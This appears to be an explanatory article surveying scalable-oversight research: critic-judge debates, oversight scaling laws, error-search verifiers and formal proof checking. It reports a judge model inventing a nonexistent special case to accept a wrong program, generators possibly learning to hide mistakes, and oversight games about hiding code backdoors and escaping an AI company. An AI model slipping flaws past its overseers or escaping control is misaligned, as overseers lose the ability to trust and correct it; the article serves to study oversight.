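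The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is less impressive. This judge accepted many more wrong solutions when it saw the generator's defense, and debate reversed most of that increase. It still accepted more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw the solution alone. But debate roughly halved its total errors compared with seeing the solution alone, because wrongly rejected solutions fell from 21.0% of all solutions to 0.8%.

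The rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings that benefited, the verdict after a full debate matched the verdict after the critic's first assessment on 94–99% of solutions. One critique also takes much less compute than a debate. A second independent generator that defended its own solution did not have the same effect, so the benefit doesn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

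### When a critique helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, critiques help a weaker judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims.

A generator that is better at solving the problems does not always meet the first condition. gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the problems and its judge solved 59%, but as a critic it classified solutions slightly worse than the judge did alone. For the smaller Qwen pair, the critic's advantage was 0.7 points.

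To measure how often judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model label samples of the judges' explanations. In the pairings that benefited, 78–100% of correct verdicts rested on checks the judge had done itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 67–82% without a critic and only 16–31% with one. The critique seems to have led it to stop checking. No person verified these labels, but the drop is large.

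One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Qwen3.5-122B's program used n as the minimum total, but the correct minimum is 2n − 1. When the 35B judge saw only the program, it worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

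gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection very differently. The program under review printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer is 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge replied that the program had a special case for 0, which it doesn't, and accepted it with 99% confidence.

If the critic is the better classifier, a developer could use its verdict and drop the judge. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. In the Claude pairing, the critic wrongly endorsed 20.2% of all solutions and the judge then wrongly accepted 18.5%, so the judge seems to have largely adopted the critic's mistakes. A separate judge is still worth having if the developer trusts it more than the critic. But these critics were told to be accurate, and the experiment doesn't show how the judge would perform against a critic that tried to mislead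 it.

When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge needed less help.

Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either one alone would be enough. Those two pairings also both involved programming and comparatively small models. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis and suggest testing the critic and the judge on a small labeled sample before relying on them. They didn't train a policy on the verdicts, so a generator trained that way might learn to write mistakes that both the critic and the judge miss.

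### Earlier debate experiments

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argue for opposite answers to two-option questions. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. On some tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. Debate helped every judge on those tasks except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the article helped more.

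On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, the gains mostly disappeared. As a judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

In each of these debates, one debater had to defend the wrong answer, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that there was an objection. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree, so whether it agreed or objected was informative even without its arguments. This may partly explain why their gains were larger, but the tasks and models also differed.

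Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also studied cases where the generator argued for its own answer. Without an opponent, it convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

The same paper examines 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw. As with gpt-oss-20B, the judge failed to use information that was in the transcript.

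### Oversight across a rating gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how a weaker overseer's chances depend on the gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game, in which the stronger model tries to get something past the weaker one. Each model has a rating for each role, on the scale used in chess. The overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's game rating − overseer's game rating) / 400)).

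The game rating in turn depends on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with the AI's Chatbot Arena rating. They model the game rating as flat for AIs too weak to play, then rising linearly with general ability, then flat again once more ability no longer helps.

The overseer's chance of beating a stronger opponent depends as much on how quickly game skill rises with general ability as on the gap in general ability. Suppose the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and the two would be evenly matched in the game if their general ratings were equal. If game skill rises one point for each point of general ability, the overseer wins 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%, of the time. If it rises half a point, the gap in the game is 200 points and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If it doesn't rise at all, the overseer wins half the time.

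Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes for four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding backdoors in code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. In debate, the judges improved with general ability but the debaters hardly did, which favors oversight. With backdoors, the attacker gained more from ability than the inspector did. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This is an exception to the pattern that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, although the backdoors were simple, deliberate flaws that were often obvious to people.

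Trusted models can also cross a large gap in stages, with each overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an equally able opponent, and both game ratings rise one for one with general ability, a single step across 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without that advantage, the single step succeeds 9% of the time, while the two smaller steps each succeed 24% of the time and both succeed only 6% of the time.

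Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of stages, the success rate across a 400-point gap is 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for backdoors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from a coin flip, and the rates generally fall further as the gap grows. These are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. They also apply to opponents that are trying to win, whereas most wrong answers are honest mistakes.

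### Easier answers and more judges

A developer can also train the generator to write answers that a weak judge can check more easily. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with *prover–verifier games*, which Elasky and colleagues describe as repeatedly training a generator to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. The training aims for legible answers, which may still be wrong. A clearly written mistake should be easier to catch, but a generator rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to hide its mistakes. The training therefore has to penalize convincing wrong answers, which probably requires problems with known solutions.

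Several weak judges together may do better than one, but a simple majority vote wastes some of their information. As in the self-improvement loops, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / TNR. For a lenient judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 17%, these factors are 1.14 and 0.29, so a rejection is much more informative than an acceptance.

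If a generator is right 70% of the time and three such judges with independent errors all accept a response, the probability that the response is correct rises to 78%. If two accept and one rejects, the probability falls to 47%, even though a majority vote would accept the response. Real judges share many of their errors, so a panel usually helps less than this calculation suggests.

Repeated votes from a single judge soon stop helping. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had gpt-oss-120B judge each mathematics solution up to 64 times and counted its rejections. With a fixed limit on how many correct solutions could be rejected, the share of incorrect solutions rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) rose at first as votes were added, then leveled off.

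### Finding errors and confirming them

Nie and colleagues' alternative, OSVerify, searches for errors in one step and judges them in another. It is designed for cases where a model produces many solutions, few are correct, and experts have to review every solution the judge accepts. The experts read an average of 1 / precision solutions for each correct one, so at a precision of 25% they read four. Because correct solutions are rare and valuable, Nie and colleagues fix the share of them that the judge may reject, for example at 5%, and then try to maximize TNR.

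OSVerify works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution in half, and then may split each half again.
2. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, always with the full text in view.
3. A validator examines each alleged error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times per error.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one alleged error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

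The idea is that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs from First Proof, gpt-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging alleged errors. The validator also can't rely on a general impression of the solution, because it checks only one claim.

However, a broad search gives the validator more chances to reject a correct solution. If the validator wrongly confirmed 1% of imaginary errors, and the search proposed 20 of them for a correct solution, that solution would be rejected 18% of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained the validator with reinforcement learning to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. The table shows the TNR with gpt-oss-120B when at most 5% of correct solutions may be rejected.

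| Test set | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Based on the Putnam figures, if 5% of solutions were correct, experts would read about 13 solutions for each correct one with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained validator. OSVerify makes more model calls, but it also beat voting on First Proof when both had the same token budget.

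The gain from training on the Putnam set may be misleading. The correct solutions in that set are official, while frontier models wrote the wrong ones, so a validator could learn to recognize the source instead of the errors. Training helped much less on First Proof and not at all on Hard2Verify. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they report results, which inflates the results of every method in the table. Still, the untrained version beat voting on all three sets, using a judge the researchers chose because it was weaker than current models.

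OSVerify found an error that twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that those reviewers included GPT-6 Astra, while OSVerify ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a single case, and Liu is one of OSVerify's developers, but it suggests that a well-organized search can make up for a weaker model.

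### Tests and their faults

All of these methods still rely on a model's opinion of a text. You et al. survey judges that gather evidence before deciding, such as by running code or looking up documents. They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly concern preferences, where there may be little to look up.

The result of running a program on a test doesn't depend on whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program, or on how confident the comments in the code are. But someone has to write the test, and it may be faulty. Elasky and colleagues used several LLMs to audit the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and found problems with 646 of them. They recorded 552 ambiguous task descriptions, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests that a trivial program could pass. One test required three files to have the same name, which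 no real file system would allow.

Such faults can make a judge seem less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment on this benchmark, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tests and descriptions.

### Formal proof as a judge

Tests can miss a mistake, but even a very capable author can't get a false step past a proof checker such as Lean.

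OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows why weaker judges need help. Its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, far more than experts could review quickly. About 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), and Liu estimates that about half were unverified at release. OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts within days and withdrew three others over a sign error.

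OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, later reviewed 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. A written proof can therefore contain errors even when its theorem is true, and readers who rely on its details need those errors fixed.

Formal proofs can also be far too long for any person to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 appeared as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Lean checks every line, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the final theorem and the definitions it uses correctly express the hypothesis.

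Checking that a formal statement matches the informal claim can be difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one and over credit for the result, neither of which Lean can settle.

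A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. A theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is easy to prove, whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that looks for such empty statements before it attempts any proofs. The system also checks the meaning of each statement and tests it with numbers, which can expose a wrong sign or a missing assumption. AI agents correct the simple mistakes and refer the rest to people. The final proofs must not contain "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.
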